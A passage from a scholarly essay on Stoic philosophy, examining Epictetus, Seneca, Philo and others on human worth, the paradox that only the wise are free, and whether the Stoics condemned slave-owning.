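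Plutarch's other objection comes from Chrysippus's own books. Chrysippus admitted that it would be silly to praise a man for bravely holding out a finger or putting up with a fly bite, even though these are acts of virtue. He also said that some faults in a friend deserve no notice and others should end the friendship. Plutarch asks where these differences come from if no virtue is greater than another and no fault worse than another.

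The Stoics have a good explanation for why people don't praise someone for enduring a fly bite. People praise an act for what it reveals about the person, and enduring a fly bite reveals nothing because a coward could do it. A brave man is just as brave when a fly bites him as when he stands his ground in battle. Roman historians recorded the courage of generals far more often than that of kitchen slaves, and on this account the difference lay in what people saw. The Stoics have more difficulty with a friend's faults. If all faults are equally bad, the only reason to end a friendship over one and not another seems to be how much harm it does, and for a Stoic most harm of this kind concerns externals.

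### The price a person puts on his will

In *Discourses* 1.2, Epictetus asks how a person can stay true to his character. He starts by claiming that people can bear nearly anything they find reasonable. Spartans, for example, put up with whipping once they have learned there is a reason for it. But people disagree about what is reasonable, partly because they have different ideas of what suits them.

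His example is holding a chamber pot for somebody else. He does not say that the man holding it is a slave, but the penalty for refusing is a flogging and no food. One man finds it reasonable to hold the pot because he considers only the punishment for refusing. Another cannot bear to hold it and, in George Long's translation, cannot bear to let anyone hold it for him either. Taken seriously, the second man's attitude would be as awkward for masters as for slaves, since masters have the pot held for them.

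Someone then asks Epictetus whether he should hold the pot. Epictetus tells him that eating is worth more than not eating, and being flogged is worse than not being flogged, so if the man measures his interests that way, he should hold it. The man says that this would be beneath him. Epictetus replies that only the man can bring that into the calculation, because only he knows how much he is worth to himself, and "men sell themselves at various prices."

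Epictetus's next example is Agrippinus, a senator under Nero. According to Long's notes to Epictetus, Nero liked to get impoverished descendants of noble families to appear on the stage. When a man called Florus was wondering whether to perform, Agrippinus told him to go ahead. Florus asked why he was not going himself, and Agrippinus said that he did not even consider it. He said that anyone who starts to calculate the value of externals in such a matter has nearly forgotten his own character. Florus thought of himself as one thread among the many in a tunic, but Agrippinus wanted to be the purple, the small bright part that makes the rest look good. Epictetus also cites the senator Helvidius Priscus, who defied the emperor Vespasian.

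It is hard to tell how much contempt Epictetus puts into "go and hold the chamber pot." He has just said that for one man holding it is reasonable, and elsewhere he treats obeying ordinary orders as a game that does a person no harm. On that reading, the line is straightforward advice. But a man who weighs meals against floggings is making the sort of calculation that Agrippinus despised. Epictetus probably wanted his students to feel uncomfortable. They were unlikely ever to hold a chamber pot, but many would have to decide how far to flatter an emperor for a post.

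On either reading, the same task can be no loss to one person and a great loss to another, depending on what he thinks of it. This seems to favour people who think little of themselves, since a slave who has learned to expect nothing better can hold the pot without selling anything. But Epictetus also tells his students that if they must sell their will, they should not sell it for a small sum. Nobody can sell a thing too cheaply unless it has value apart from the asking price, and Epictetus thinks the will has such value because it is a part of God. A person's self-set price is therefore his opinion of his shared worth, and that opinion can be wrong.

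A master cannot decide a slave's self-set worth. He can offer food and threaten a flogging, but the slave decides what he will do to get the food or avoid the flogging. Slavery can still lower self-set worth over time, and damages it more easily than the other two kinds, because a child whom everybody treats as property may grow up believing that he is nothing more. Epictetus's remedy is to remind people that they are children of God, so that they do not think meanly of themselves (1.3). He taught this to the sons of slave-owners, though it may well be the most useful part of his philosophy for slaves.

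People can also set their own worth too high, or attach it to the wrong thing. Epictetus admires an Olympic athlete who chose to die rather than let doctors save him by amputating his genitals. He says that the athlete died like a man, and one who had competed at Olympia. He also says that he would let someone cut off his own head before he would shave his beard. The beard marked him as a philosopher, and Long's notes suggest that he has in mind Domitian's expulsion of the philosophers, when some of them shaved to hide what they were. But the athlete gave up his life for a part of his body, which the Stoics call an indifferent.

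When somebody asks how a person can know what suits his character, Epictetus says that the bull knows its own powers when the lion attacks. This is a weak test, because a vain man also feels sure of his powers.

### Rank, and the cobbler Felicio

Rank has nothing to do with worth in any of these senses, although people constantly confuse the two. The cobbler whom Epaphroditus sold as useless and then courted was called Felicio, or Felicion in Long's spelling (1.19). Epictetus wishes someone would throw him out of the imperial bedchamber, so that the people who now find him sensible would think him a fool again.

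Epictetus also makes fun of the respect that people pay to the man in charge of Caesar's close stool, a chair with a chamber pot in it. In 1.2 a slave holds a chamber pot, a task that Epictetus's hearer thinks is beneath him. In 1.19 a man does nearly the same work for an emperor, and people suddenly consider him wise.

According to Epictetus, much of what passes for respect is only interest in what a person can do. When a tyrant boasts that everyone pays attention to him, Epictetus replies that he also pays attention to his platter, washing and wiping it because he needs it. The tyrant says he can cut off Epictetus's head. Epictetus agrees that this is a reason to take notice, and says he will respect the tyrant as he would a fever, which had its own altar in Rome. But the tyrant cannot make anyone want to be like him, as people want to be like Socrates. Epictetus also describes a newly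 appointed tribune who has his eyes and neck kissed and goes to the Capitol to offer a sacrifice, and remarks that nobody ever offered a sacrifice because he had good desires.

Market price is as misleading a guide to worth as rank. In letter 27 of *Seneca's Moral Epistles 1-65*, Seneca describes Calvisius Sabinus, a rich man who wanted to seem learned but could not remember the names of Homer's heroes. He bought a slave who knew all of Homer by heart, another who knew Hesiod, and one for each of the nine lyric poets, at a hundred thousand sesterces each. He believed that he knew whatever anyone in his household knew. When a hanger-on suggested he take up wrestling, Sabinus, who was thin and sickly, said he could not. The man told him to think of all his healthy slaves. Seneca concludes that nobody can borrow or buy a sound mind.

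The slaves in this story were very expensive, but what they had learned for Sabinus was not wisdom either. Seneca still brings some rank into it, since he starts by saying that Sabinus had the bank account and the brains of a freedman, a class that later included Epictetus.

### Whether the Stoics had a concept of human dignity

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, states in its first article that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights, have reason and conscience, and should treat one another in a spirit of brotherhood. Epictetus would have been familiar with the ideas of shared reason and brotherhood. Whether he had a concept of dignity in the modern sense depends largely on whether dignity must entail rights.

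In *The Cosmopolitan Tradition*, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum finds something very close to the modern idea of dignity in the tradition that the Stoics took over from Diogenes the Cynic. Asked where he came from, Diogenes answered "a citizen of the world", and when Alexander the Great offered him anything he wanted, he told Alexander to get out of his light. Nussbaum takes this second story as an image of a human dignity that shines by itself once rank no longer overshadows it. She argues that, in this tradition, everyone with a basic capacity for moral learning and choice has equal dignity, whatever their birth or luck. She rejects the view of some recent scholars that the idea of dignity comes entirely from the ranks of hierarchical societies.

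Shared worth fits Nussbaum's description well. It is equal, no ruler confers it, and it does not depend on success. But the scholars she rejects have a point, because Epictetus explains this worth in the language of rank. He calls human beings sons of Zeus and compares this to being adopted by Caesar. Since everyone has this highest birth, it cannot raise one human being above another, so Nussbaum is right about the result, although it still raises human beings above animals.

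Equal worth does not settle what people may do to one another. Inner-worth dignity is a value within the person that treatment and rank cannot change, while status dignity is a standing that other people can grant, deny or take away. Epictetus claimed inner-worth dignity for every slave, but in Roman law a slave had almost no status dignity. Rights belong mostly with status, because a right is a claim that others must respect and that the holder, or someone acting for him, can press. A slave could not base a claim before a magistrate on being a son of Zeus. Reed-Guevara writes that Seneca's view makes all people equal under the gods, but the equality went little further.

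Ancient thinkers could admit that slaves were human without giving them legal equality. In *Aristotle, Stoicism and Cosmopolitan Political Thought*, Burns (2007) describes a dispute about why, in Aristotle, the law treats the two parties to a case as equals. Ernest Weinrib thinks Aristotle tacitly assumed they were equal as persons. Steven Heyman thinks they were equal because they were free members of the same city, which would leave slaves out. Burns notes that Aristotle, though he defended slavery, sometimes says outright that slaves are human beings, and even that a master can be friends with a slave in so far as the slave is human.

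Burns also argues that the usual picture of the Stoics is too abstract. He relies on Cicero, who was not a Stoic but is a main source for their political thought. For Cicero, people are equal as human beings but also have duties that come with their place in a particular society. If slavery is one such place, a slave can be anyone's equal as a human being and still owe his master labour.

Epictetus's ideas give masters duties but do not yet give slaves rights, though someone could try to build rights from them. He thinks there is a divine law above the human one. He also holds that Zeus made rational beings so that none of them can secure its own good without contributing something to the common good (1.19). But a master owes the resulting duties to God or to his own character, which does not yet entitle a slave to demand anything. Epictetus mostly uses shared worth to explain how a person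 should treat himself. He says that soldiers swear to put Caesar's safety before everything, and that people ought to swear to honour themselves before everything (1.14). The Universal Declaration, by contrast, is mainly about how other people and governments must treat a person.

Nussbaum, who calls the tradition noble but flawed, therefore has the stronger argument about equality. The Stoics held that all people have an equal worth that no misfortune can destroy, which was far more than Aristotle allowed. But they did not derive rights from this worth, so accepting Epictetus's teaching gave a slave no new legal claim.

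### People without developed reason

If shared worth comes from possessing reason, it is unclear what the Stoics should say about human beings who lack it. Epictetus says that God made one animal to be eaten, another to work the fields and another to supply cheese, and that none of them needs understanding for that (1.6). He says that animals in general exist to serve and not for themselves (1.16). Aristotle said something very similar of natural slaves, but the Stoics drew the line between human beings and animals instead of between one human being and another.

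Infants have not yet developed reason, some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will, and people with advanced dementia have lost much of it. On Nussbaum's account, dignity in this tradition belongs to those above a threshold of moral capacity. She says the tradition explicitly excludes animals, and some versions less explicitly exclude people with severe cognitive disabilities. She thinks any modern version must correct this. She exempts Diogenes from this criticism because he did not limit his community to rational beings.

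Aristotle's natural slave could follow reason but not direct a life by it. The Stoics answered, in effect, that no such people exist, but they did not say that owning such people would be wrong if they did exist. Someone with a severe intellectual disability may fit Aristotle's description fairly well, and in that case the Stoic reply does not protect them.

Epictetus plainly cared about some people who could not reason. He rebukes a father who fled his home because he could not bear to watch his small daughter's illness (1.11). He attacks Epicurus for advising the wise man not to bring up children, pointing out that even sheep and wolves do not desert their young (1.23). He also adopted a child. But in both passages he argues about what parents naturally feel and ought to do. He does not say that the child has standing of its own, and his argument would do little for an infant whom nobody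 loved.

He comes closer in 1.18, where he says that killing a robber for his moral blindness would be as inhuman as killing a man because he was blind and deaf. He takes it for granted that disability is no reason to kill anyone. A blind man can still reason, though, so the comparison does not cover people who cannot.

One possible answer is that shared worth belongs to every member of a rational kind, whether or not that member can reason. Epictetus often thinks in terms of kinds. He says that living beings with different constitutions have different ends (1.6), and he might have said that a person with dementia still has a human constitution, which illness has damaged, just as a blind man still belongs to a species that sees. This would cover infants and disabled people, but it would base a person's worth on what other human beings can typically do. Epictetus usually bases it on the person's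 own will and how he uses it.

Epictetus could also keep the threshold and accept that people below it lack shared worth, but that would undo much of what he says about slavery. A master can wreck a slave's mind by harming his body, and if shared worth requires a working capacity for reason, the master can destroy that worth too. Epictetus can say that no master can ever take away a slave's shared worth only if people keep it after they lose their reason.

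## Freedom and slavery as conditions of the will

Epictetus thought that being sold could not take away the worth a slave shares with all people, and that birth, money and high office could not make a master free. The Stoics expressed the second idea in one of their best-known paradoxes, that only the wise person is free and everyone else is a slave.

A paradox in this sense is a claim that goes against common opinion. Epictetus quotes Cleanthes as saying that philosophers may contradict opinion but do not contradict reason (4.1.173). F. H. Colson's introduction, reprinted in Early Jewish Writings' *Philo*, lists other Stoic paradoxes, such as that only the wise man is rich, or noble, or even a cobbler. Colson thinks the more sensible ones are almost truisms. If virtue is the only good, only a virtuous person has any wealth or freedom worth the name.

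### Three kinds of slavery

Diogenes Laertius records that the Stoics defined freedom as the power of independent action and slavery as the lack of it (7.121–122). "Slavery" could also mean subordination, or possession and subordination together. The counterpart of this last condition is lordship, which he says is also an evil.

A person can meet one of these conditions without meeting all of them. A rich man who cannot stop gambling lacks independent action, though he takes orders from nobody. A sailor is subordinate to his captain, but the captain doesn't own him. A cook bought at the market is both owned by his master and subordinate to him. If the cook were wise, he would be free in the sense that matters to the Stoics but still a slave in law. The paradox would be plainly false as a claim about law, and the Stoics evidently knew this, because they kept the other two senses of "slavery".

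Their list leaves out possession without subordination. Philo, a Jewish philosopher who lived in Alexandria in the early first century CE, gives an example in *Every Good Man Is Free*, which Colson considers the fullest surviving defence of the paradox. Philo says that a man who buys a lion will learn from one threatening look that he has bought himself a tyrant (40). He thinks a wise man is even harder to enslave than a lion.

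Philo also denies that taking orders makes anyone a slave. Soldiers dig ditches and carry loads like pack animals, and nobody thinks less of them (32–33). He then denies that being sold makes anyone a slave, since fathers have paid pirates to get their sons back (37). This argument is poor, because a ransom frees a captive, while a buyer at a slave market means to keep the person he buys. The mistake doesn't undermine Philo's case, because he has already set slavery of the body aside as a matter of luck (18).

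Cicero treats the same paradox in the fifth of his *Stoic Paradoxes*. In lines George Long quotes in his notes on Perseids, Cicero defines freedom as the power to live as you wish, which is close to the Roman lawyers' definition. He then asks who lives as he wishes except the person who follows what is right. According to Colson, Cicero counts people devoted to works of art and statesmen who serve the crowd among the slaves.

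Dio Chrysostom, a Greek orator about the same age as Epictetus, wrote two speeches on slavery. In one he concludes that freedom is knowledge of what is permitted and what is forbidden, and slavery is ignorance of it. In the other, two men quarrel over whether one of them is a slave and end up asking whether anyone ever acquired a slave justly in the first place, a question the paradox alone does not answer.

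### Why Epictetus thinks no bad person is free

Epictetus begins his long discourse on freedom by defining the free person, much as Cicero does, as someone who lives as he wishes. Nobody can compel or hinder him, he gets what he desires, and he never falls into what he is trying to avoid. Epictetus then argues that nobody wishes to live in error, or to be deceived, unjust or discontented, but bad people live this way. So no bad person lives as he wishes, and no bad person is free (4.1.1–5).

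Nobody wants to be unjust as such, but a guardian who steals his ward's inheritance wants the money, and he gets it. Epictetus would say that the guardian wanted the money only because he thought it would make him happy, and that he was wrong. This reply works only if virtue is what makes people happy, so the paradox follows from Stoic ethics and cannot be used to prove it.

Later in the discourse Epictetus explains why freedom should belong to the wise in particular (4.1.62–64). A person who knows how to write or play the lute can do so without hindrance, so a person who wants to live without hindrance needs to know how to live. A critic could object that a scribe also needs a pen, which somebody can take away. But Epictetus thinks that living well consists in making good use of whatever one has, so a master cannot stop a slave from living well by taking his things.

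### The senator, the lover and the freed slave

Epictetus says that a man who has twice held the consulship, Rome's highest office, will happily hear that only the wise are free if someone adds that he is wise. If someone tells him instead that he is as much a slave as a man who has been sold three times, he will reach for the whip. He will object that his parents were free, nobody has a deed of sale for him, he is a senator and a friend of Caesar, and he owns many slaves.

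Epictetus replies that the senator's father was probably the same kind of slave, and that noble ancestors are no use to a coward. He then asks whether acting unwillingly and under compulsion has anything to do with slavery. The senator concedes that it does, but asks who could compel him except Caesar, the lord of all. Epictetus points out that the senator has just admitted to having a master. He adds that the senator should take no comfort in sharing this master with everyone else, because that only makes him a slave in a great house (4.1.6–14).

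Epictetus asks the senator whether he has ever been in love, and whether he has ever flattered a pet slave or kissed the slave's feet. The senator would think it monstrous if someone forced him to kiss Caesar's feet. Epictetus's example of a lover is Thrasonides, a soldier in a comedy by the Greek playwright Menander. Thrasonides wanders about at night when his own slave would not dare to go out. He complains that a cheap girl has enslaved him, though no enemy ever could. He weeps, sends her presents, and calls for a sword (4.1.15–23).

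Diogenes Laertius reports that other Stoics praised Thrasonides for leaving the woman alone because she hated him, although he had her in his power. Epictetus does not mention that the girl who has supposedly enslaved Thrasonides is his captive in the play. Unlike his slavery, which would end if he fell out of love with her, hers would continue whatever she felt about him.

The third figure is a slave who longs for his freedom and imagines that he will be happy as soon as he has it, talking to everyone as an equal and going wherever he pleases. Then his master frees him, and he has nowhere to eat. He looks for someone to flatter in return for dinner, or he sells his body. If he does get rich, he falls miserably in love. He now has several masters instead of one, and he misses his old life, when someone else clothed, fed and nursed him and he did only a few jobs in return.

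The freed slave in Arrian's *Discourses of Epictetus* decides that he needs the gold ring of the equestrian order, and he puts up with whatever it takes to get one. Then he thinks a military campaign will solve his problems. He suffers on it like a criminal but still asks for a second and a third. Finally he enters the senate, where he serves in "the handsomest and sleekest slavery" (4.1.33–40, trans. W. A. Oldfather).

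According to Epictetus, the man keeps making the same mistake. People share a general idea of evil as something harmful that they ought to avoid, but they go wrong when they apply it. One man thinks his evil is poverty, another a harsh father, and another Caesar's dislike of him (4.1.41–45), just as the slave thought his was slavery.

Epictetus was a freedman and had probably seen people go through the first stages of this. But he chose an unlucky man as his example. Some freed slaves had trades and savings, and they did not have to flatter anyone for their dinner. Even the man in the story had gained something, though he does not mention it when he misses the old days. Nobody could sell him any more, and a court could hear his evidence without torturing him first. He may well have been unhappy, but he could still have been better off than when he was a slave.

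Epictetus also questions a man who has become Caesar's friend. The man sleeps badly because people keep coming in to say that Caesar is awake. He is hurt if Caesar does not invite him to dinner, and when he is invited, he eats like a slave at his master's table, afraid of saying something foolish. Epictetus remarks that a slave would fear only a flogging, but a man of his importance fears losing his head (4.1.45–50).

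To judge whether a man is a slave, Epictetus tells his students to ignore his ancestry and whether he was ever sold. If they hear him say "master" from the heart, they should call him a slave, even if he has a consul's twelve attendants. If he seems cheerful, they should still find out whether his opinions leave him open to compulsion before calling him free. If his opinions do, Epictetus calls him a slave enjoying the Saturnalia while his master is out of town (4.1.57–58). The master is anyone who can give or withhold something the man wants.

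For Epictetus, a person can be a slave even when nobody is interfering with him. Modern defenders of freedom as non-domination agree, but they want to limit the master's power, while Epictetus wants the slave to give up the desires through which the master controls him.

### The tame lion and the caged bird

Between his examples of the lover and the freed slave, Epictetus discusses animals (4.1.24–31). People keep tame lions confined and feed them, and some take them around. Nobody would call such a lion free, he says, and the more softly it lives, the more slavish its life is. He asks what lion would choose to live this way if it could think.

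The tame lion shows no sign that anything is wrong, but Epictetus asks what it would choose if it understood its situation, so he does not take its contentment as evidence that it is free. He does not explain why comfort makes things worse, but the reason follows from his definition of a master as anyone who controls what you want. A keeper who provides better meat has a stronger hold on the lion, whereas a starved and beaten lion would at least try to get out. The freed slave who misses being fed and clothed by someone else is in much the same state as the tame lion, and so is Caesar's friend, who keeps accepting the dinners that frighten him.

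Some birds, by contrast, starve themselves rather than live in a cage, and the rest pine and escape as soon as they find an opening. Epictetus imagines somebody asking a caged bird what is wrong with its life. The bird answers that it was born to fly where it likes, live in the open air and sing when it pleases, and that its keeper has taken all this away and now asks what the harm is. Epictetus concludes that we should call free only those animals that refuse to endure captivity and escape it by dying.

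The caged bird has lost its freedom of movement, which Epictetus would call an external in a human being. A slave could make nearly the same speech as the bird, and Epictetus would tell him that only his body was in the cage. He can defend the difference by appealing to nature. Flying is essential to a bird's nature, whereas a human being's nature is to reason and choose, so a cage takes much less from a person. In George Long's translation the birds desire their "natural liberty", which suits the bird's speech better than Oldfather's "physical freedom".

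The defence only partly succeeds. Later in the discourse Epictetus says that it is human nature to do good, co-operate with others and wish them well. A master who locks a slave up, or sells him away from his family, leaves him free to wish people well but makes it very hard to co-operate with them. The next example does not fit the defence either. Epictetus quotes a letter in which Diogenes the Cynic tells the Persian king that he can no more enslave the Athenians than he could enslave fish, because they would die as soon as he caught them. If captivity affects only the body, the Athenians had no reason to die, since they could have lived under Persian rule with their wills intact.

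Epictetus seems inconsistent about ordinary freedom. His students, like most people, hated the thought of captivity, and he used this to make them want inner freedom. But the birds and the Athenians in his examples hated ordinary captivity, and if they were right to, ordinary freedom is worth more than he allows elsewhere.

### Wanting what God wants

In 4.1.89–100, Epictetus explains how a person could have the freedom he describes. He says he has submitted his impulses to God. If God wills that he have a fever, go to the rack or die, he wills it too, so nobody can hinder or compel him any more than they could Zeus. Since he admits later in the discourse that he is not yet free, he must be speaking here as the person he is trying to become.

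On the Stoic view, people feel hindered when what they want differs from what happens. If everything happens as God wills, a person who wants whatever God wants will never feel hindered.

Epictetus explains why the partner has to be God by describing a cautious traveller who hears that there are robbers on the road and waits to join an ambassador or a governor. Someone looking for the same protection in life might attach himself to a rich man, but the rich can also lose their wealth to robbers or bad luck. He might become Caesar's friend, but he would have to put up with a great deal first, and Caesar could die or turn against him. If he fled to the desert, he could still catch a fever. Epictetus concludes that only God is a companion who will never fail him.

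Attaching oneself to God means wanting what he wants, which a person learns by looking at how God runs the world. God gives people only their will outright and lends them everything else. Epictetus compares the body to a loaded donkey that a soldier may requisition. Its owner should look after it for as long as he can but let it go when the soldier takes hold of it, because if he resists he will be beaten and lose the donkey anyway (4.1.79).

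Epictetus's argument depends on Stoic beliefs about God. Diogenes Laertius reports that the Stoics identified God with both reason and fate (7.135) and thought that he ordered the world by providence (7.138). The argument requires God to be perfectly rational and provident, so that whatever he wills is good. It also requires human reason to be part of God's, so that a person who follows God also follows the best part of himself.

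Without these beliefs, Epictetus's recipe would work just as well for a slave who trained himself to want whatever his master wanted, since nothing his master did would frustrate him. But nobody would call him free, and Epictetus would call him an inner slave of the worst kind. The traveller story does not explain the difference, because it only shows that human protectors are unreliable, and a master who lived for ever and never changed his mind would still be a master.

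The shared reason makes the difference. Someone who accepts the result of a sum is not obeying the mathematician who showed it to him, because he can see for himself that it is right. Philo makes a similar comparison with law (45–47). People call a city free when it lives under laws and enslaved when it lives under a tyrant, although the citizens obey in both cases. Philo concludes that a person who lives by right reason, which he calls the source of all other laws, must also be free. This is a good reason to think that a person can obey and still be free, provided he can see the reason for what he obeys.

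That condition is not always met. When a child dies, her father cannot see why it was right. He can only trust that it was, relying more on the ruler's goodness than on his own reason. The eighteenth-century translator Elizabeth Carter was dismayed that Epictetus had so little to offer a good man in distress, telling him in effect to accept things or leave life. George Long replied that Epictetus was talking to people who believed in the gods, and that a believer who still complains is past help. The reply is fair to Epictetus, but it means that people who do not think the world is well governed cannot become free in this way. They could still follow the *Handbook*'s advice to want nothing that other people control, but they would have no reason to welcome what happens to them.

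### Pride and real bondage

The paradox could undermine a master's pride, but it could also make real bondage look trivial. The classicist A. A. Long defends it in Literary Hub's *What the Stoic Philosophers Knew About Being Free*, an extract from his book *How to Be Free* (2018). He grants that its elitism and its insensitivity to actual slaves may shock people at first. But he asks them to consider how radical it was, in an economy that depended on slavery, to say that the usual division between slave and free was the wrong way to value people. If wisdom is the test, people become free through philosophy rather than manumission.

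Long is right about the paradox's effect on masters. A senator's son who accepted it could no longer look down on the slave who carried his books, since both of them were slaves in the sense that mattered. In Epictetus's account of Diogenes the Cynic, the roles are even reversed. When pirates captured Diogenes and put him up for sale, he scolded them for feeding their captives badly and looked for a slave, not a master, among the buyers. He then told the man who bought him how to dress and how to bring up his sons. Epictetus sees nothing odd in this, because a man who buys a doctor or an architect also has to follow the slave's instructions.

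Epictetus shames a consul by calling him a slave, and the insult works only because everyone present despises slaves and the consul thinks a slave is the lowest thing a person can be. The Stoic paradox changes who deserves to be called a slave, but the word remains just as contemptuous.

The opposing worry is that the doctrine draws attention away from legal slavery. Garnsey, whom Funk follows, says that the Stoics concentrated on personal freedom and treated legal slavery as insignificant. Long's own summary, that the burden of slavery moves from the outer to the inner, could serve as a statement of this charge. Epictetus makes this move in an argument about freedom and happiness (4.1.51–54). His listener agrees that freedom is the greatest good, and that nobody who has the greatest good can be unhappy. It follows that no unhappy person is free, and Epictetus remarks that he and the listener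 have now got away from buying and selling. But people who call freedom the greatest good usually mean not having a master, and plenty of people without masters are unhappy. Unless the listener had already accepted Epictetus's meaning of "freedom", he should have rejected the second premise.

Funk also reports a political version of the worry from Orlando Patterson, a sociologist who has written on the history of freedom. If only the wise are good and free and the ignorant are slavish, a small elite that thinks itself wise can use the division to justify its rule. Patterson thinks the conservative Romans who took up Stoicism under the Republic did this, and he distinguishes them from a reforming current which held that people could train themselves in virtue and that there were degrees of freedom. Funk places Epictetus's education in the reforming current.

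Philo's treatise shows that Stoic ideas could be used to defend servitude. He says that by the law of nature foolish people are the subjects of the virtuous, as cattle are of a herdsman (30). He cites the Bible story in which Isaac prays that his intemperate son Esau may serve his brother, and explains that servitude, which most people think the greatest of evils, is the greatest good for a fool (57). Aristotle had said much the same about natural slaves. But Philo starts from a Stoic premise, and since the Stoics thought nearly everyone was a fool, his conclusion would apply to nearly everyone.

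However, the Stoics thought nearly every master was a fool too. Chrysippus argued that only the wise are fit to be kings or magistrates, because rulers need to know good from evil and no bad person does. Someone who accepts this and also believes that hardly anyone has ever been wise cannot use it to defend any actual king or slave-owner. The paradox supports the powerful only if they can declare themselves wise, which is the flattery Epictetus's consul wanted to hear.

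The charge that this view trivialises bondage is harder to answer, because the comparisons in 4.1 leave out how a person gets out of each condition. The senator can retire from court, and the lover may get over the girl. If they can't, their own desires prevent them, as Epictetus says. A legal slave can also become free in the inner sense by changing what he wants, but he will still have an owner. The older definition in Diogenes Laertius handles this better than Epictetus's stories do. Under it, a Stoic can call the consul a slave because he lacks independent action, and can say that the consul's cook is a slave in a further way, because the consul owns him.

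## What the Stoics said about owning slaves

Diogenes Laertius defines the kind of slavery that the consul's cook is in, then turns to its counterpart, lordship like the consul's (in Greek *despoteia*). He writes that "this too is evil" (7.122, trans. R. D. Hicks). No other surviving sentence from the early Stoics comes so close to condemning slave-owning.

### Whether the early Stoics condemned mastery

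In Garnsey's version, which Funk quotes, the opposite of the slave's condition is "despotism, which is a bad state". In ordinary Greek a *despotēs* was anyone who owned a slave, not just a harsh ruler. Donald Robertson, in *Did Stoicism Condemn Slavery?*, therefore takes "despotism" here to mean slave-ownership. He adds that Diogenes's chapter uses the word translated as "bad" about eighteen times, always for moral badness. Christopher Gill, a specialist in ancient thought whom Robertson consulted, agreed that the passage appears to call literal slave-ownership bad, which is surprising in an ancient author.

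They are probably right about the word, but it is less clear what Diogenes's source was condemning. If the source was speaking strictly, the badness must lie in the master's character, because owning a slave is an external, like having money. But the word "too" implies that slavery is also evil, and the Stoics did not think that a wise slave had anything bad in his life. Perhaps the source used "evil" loosely, for an arrangement that is wretched for both master and slave. Or "too" may refer to the beginning of the passage, where slavery is the condition of bad people, and mastery may be the corresponding fault.

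The surrounding text favours the second reading, since it is a list of what wise and bad people are like. The next item says that the wise are kings and that kingship is rule that answers to nobody. These Stoics evidently did not mind one person holding unchecked power over others, provided he was wise. They probably objected to the master because he treats people as his belongings and uses them for his own ends.

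So the sentence is a judgment of the master's condition first, and of the institution only by implication. If mastery is a bad state, no wise person is ever in it, and a reader could conclude that people should stop owning slaves. Diogenes does not report anyone drawing this conclusion. A little later he records the doctrine that everything belongs to the wise, because the law has given them a perfect right to all things (7.125), but he does not say whether that includes slaves.

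Robertson thinks the early Stoics did draw the conclusion, and he uses Dio Chrysostom's second speech on slavery to fill in their reasoning. Dio argues that people buy slaves, inherit them or breed them at home, but that ownership always goes back to someone who captured a free person in war or by piracy. He says that capture gives no just title, and that holding a thing for a long time does not make up for having acquired it unjustly, so no later owner has a just title either (15.26). Robertson takes "subordination" in Diogenes to mean capture and "possession" to mean purchase, and concludes that Diogenes and Dio drew on the same Stoic source.

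Dio's argument is good, and very little in ancient literature attacks slavery so directly, but it is a poor guide to what Zeno thought. Diogenes does not mention capture or purchase, and people can be subordinate without having been captured. Dio studied with Musonius Rufus but was not strictly a Stoic, and his speech ends by moving from law to character, concluding that the truly free person is the one with a noble nature. Robertson attributes the sentence in Diogenes to Zeno or Chrysippus, following a French historian of 1879 who chose Zeno, but Diogenes does not name its author.

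We can conclude little from the stories about Zeno himself. Seneca wrote to his mother that Zeno was well known to have had no slaves, but Diogenes tells of Zeno flogging a slave for theft. The slave pleaded that he was fated to steal, and Zeno said he was fated to be beaten too (7.23). Robertson suggests that the slave belonged to someone else, though it would be odd for Zeno to flog another man's slave. The story may be only a joke about fate. When Zeno saw bruises on an acquaintance's slave, he criticized the man's anger, telling him that he could see its marks.

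Zeno's lost *Republic*, about the ideal city, is better evidence. Plutarch says its main idea was that all people should live as one community, like a herd grazing a common field. Robertson infers that the city could have had no slaves, because its citizens would have been equals who shared their property. That is plausible, although no surviving fragment mentions slaves. But if the city was for wise people, as many scholars think, the book gave little guidance to people in Athens who were not wise.

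### Slaves as hired workers

According to Seneca's *On Benefits* (3.22), a treatise on favours and gratitude, Chrysippus defined a slave as "a hireling for life". This definition bears on how people should treat slaves. Scholars usually read it as a rejection of Aristotle's view that some people are slaves by nature. A hired worker is no different by nature from his employer, and on this definition a slave differs from other hired workers only in how long he must serve.

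The definition of a slave as a hired worker is inaccurate, because a hired worker agrees to the job and can leave it, and a slave could do neither. It makes more sense as a standard for how masters should treat slaves, which is how Cicero uses it in *On Duties*. He says that people owe justice even to the lowest, and that it is good advice to treat slaves like hired workers, requiring their labour and giving them what is due (1.41). A master who followed this advice would feed and clothe his slaves properly, but he would still own them.

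Posidonius came closer to Aristotle's view of natural slavery. Athenaeus, a Greek writer of around 200 CE, quotes him as saying that many people whose understanding was too weak to manage their own lives had handed themselves over to cleverer people, working for them in return for the necessities of life. His example was the Mariandynians, who served the Greek city of Heraclea on the Black Sea on condition that nobody sold them abroad. Posidonius was writing history, and the arrangement was closer to serfdom than to chattel slavery. Even so, he was a leading Stoic who thought that some people's weaker minds made them better off under others. Robertson allows that Posidonius may be an exception to the school's rejection of natural slavery.

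Hecato of Rhodes, who like Posidonius had studied with Panaetius, discussed slaves as an expense. Cicero reports two of his questions (*On Duties* 3.89). The first is whether a good man may leave his slaves unfed when grain is extremely expensive. Hecato argued both sides, but Cicero says that in the end he based the man's duty more on advantage than on human feeling. The second is whether a man who has to lighten his ship at sea should throw overboard an expensive horse or a cheap slave. Cicero remarks that concern for property and human feeling lead to opposite choices here, and does not record what Hecato decided.

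These were classroom puzzles, and Hecato may have chosen the horse and the slave because he expected the choice to make people uncomfortable. But Cicero next gives a third case, in which a fool has got hold of a plank after a shipwreck. Hecato says that a wise man may not take it from him, because that would be unjust. The ship's owner may not take it either, any more than he could throw a passenger into the sea because the ship was his. In Hecato's view, no one's property rights can justify taking the free fool's life, but it is an open question whether a slave's life is worth more than a horse.

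Cicero also quotes Hecato as saying that a wise man should look after his property while doing nothing contrary to custom, law and established institutions (3.63). A man who followed that rule would have had no reason to question slavery.

### Seneca's advice to masters

Seneca wrote more about slaves than any other Stoic whose work survives. In letter 47, *On Master and Slave*, he congratulates his friend Lucilius on living on friendly terms with his slaves, then describes a rich man's dinner. The slaves stand round the table all night, hungry and silent, and the master has them beaten if they cough or hiccup. One slave mops up the guests' vomit. Another lives only to carve fat birds correctly. The wine-server has a soldier's build, but his master makes him dress like a woman, has his beard plucked out and expects sex from him afterwards.

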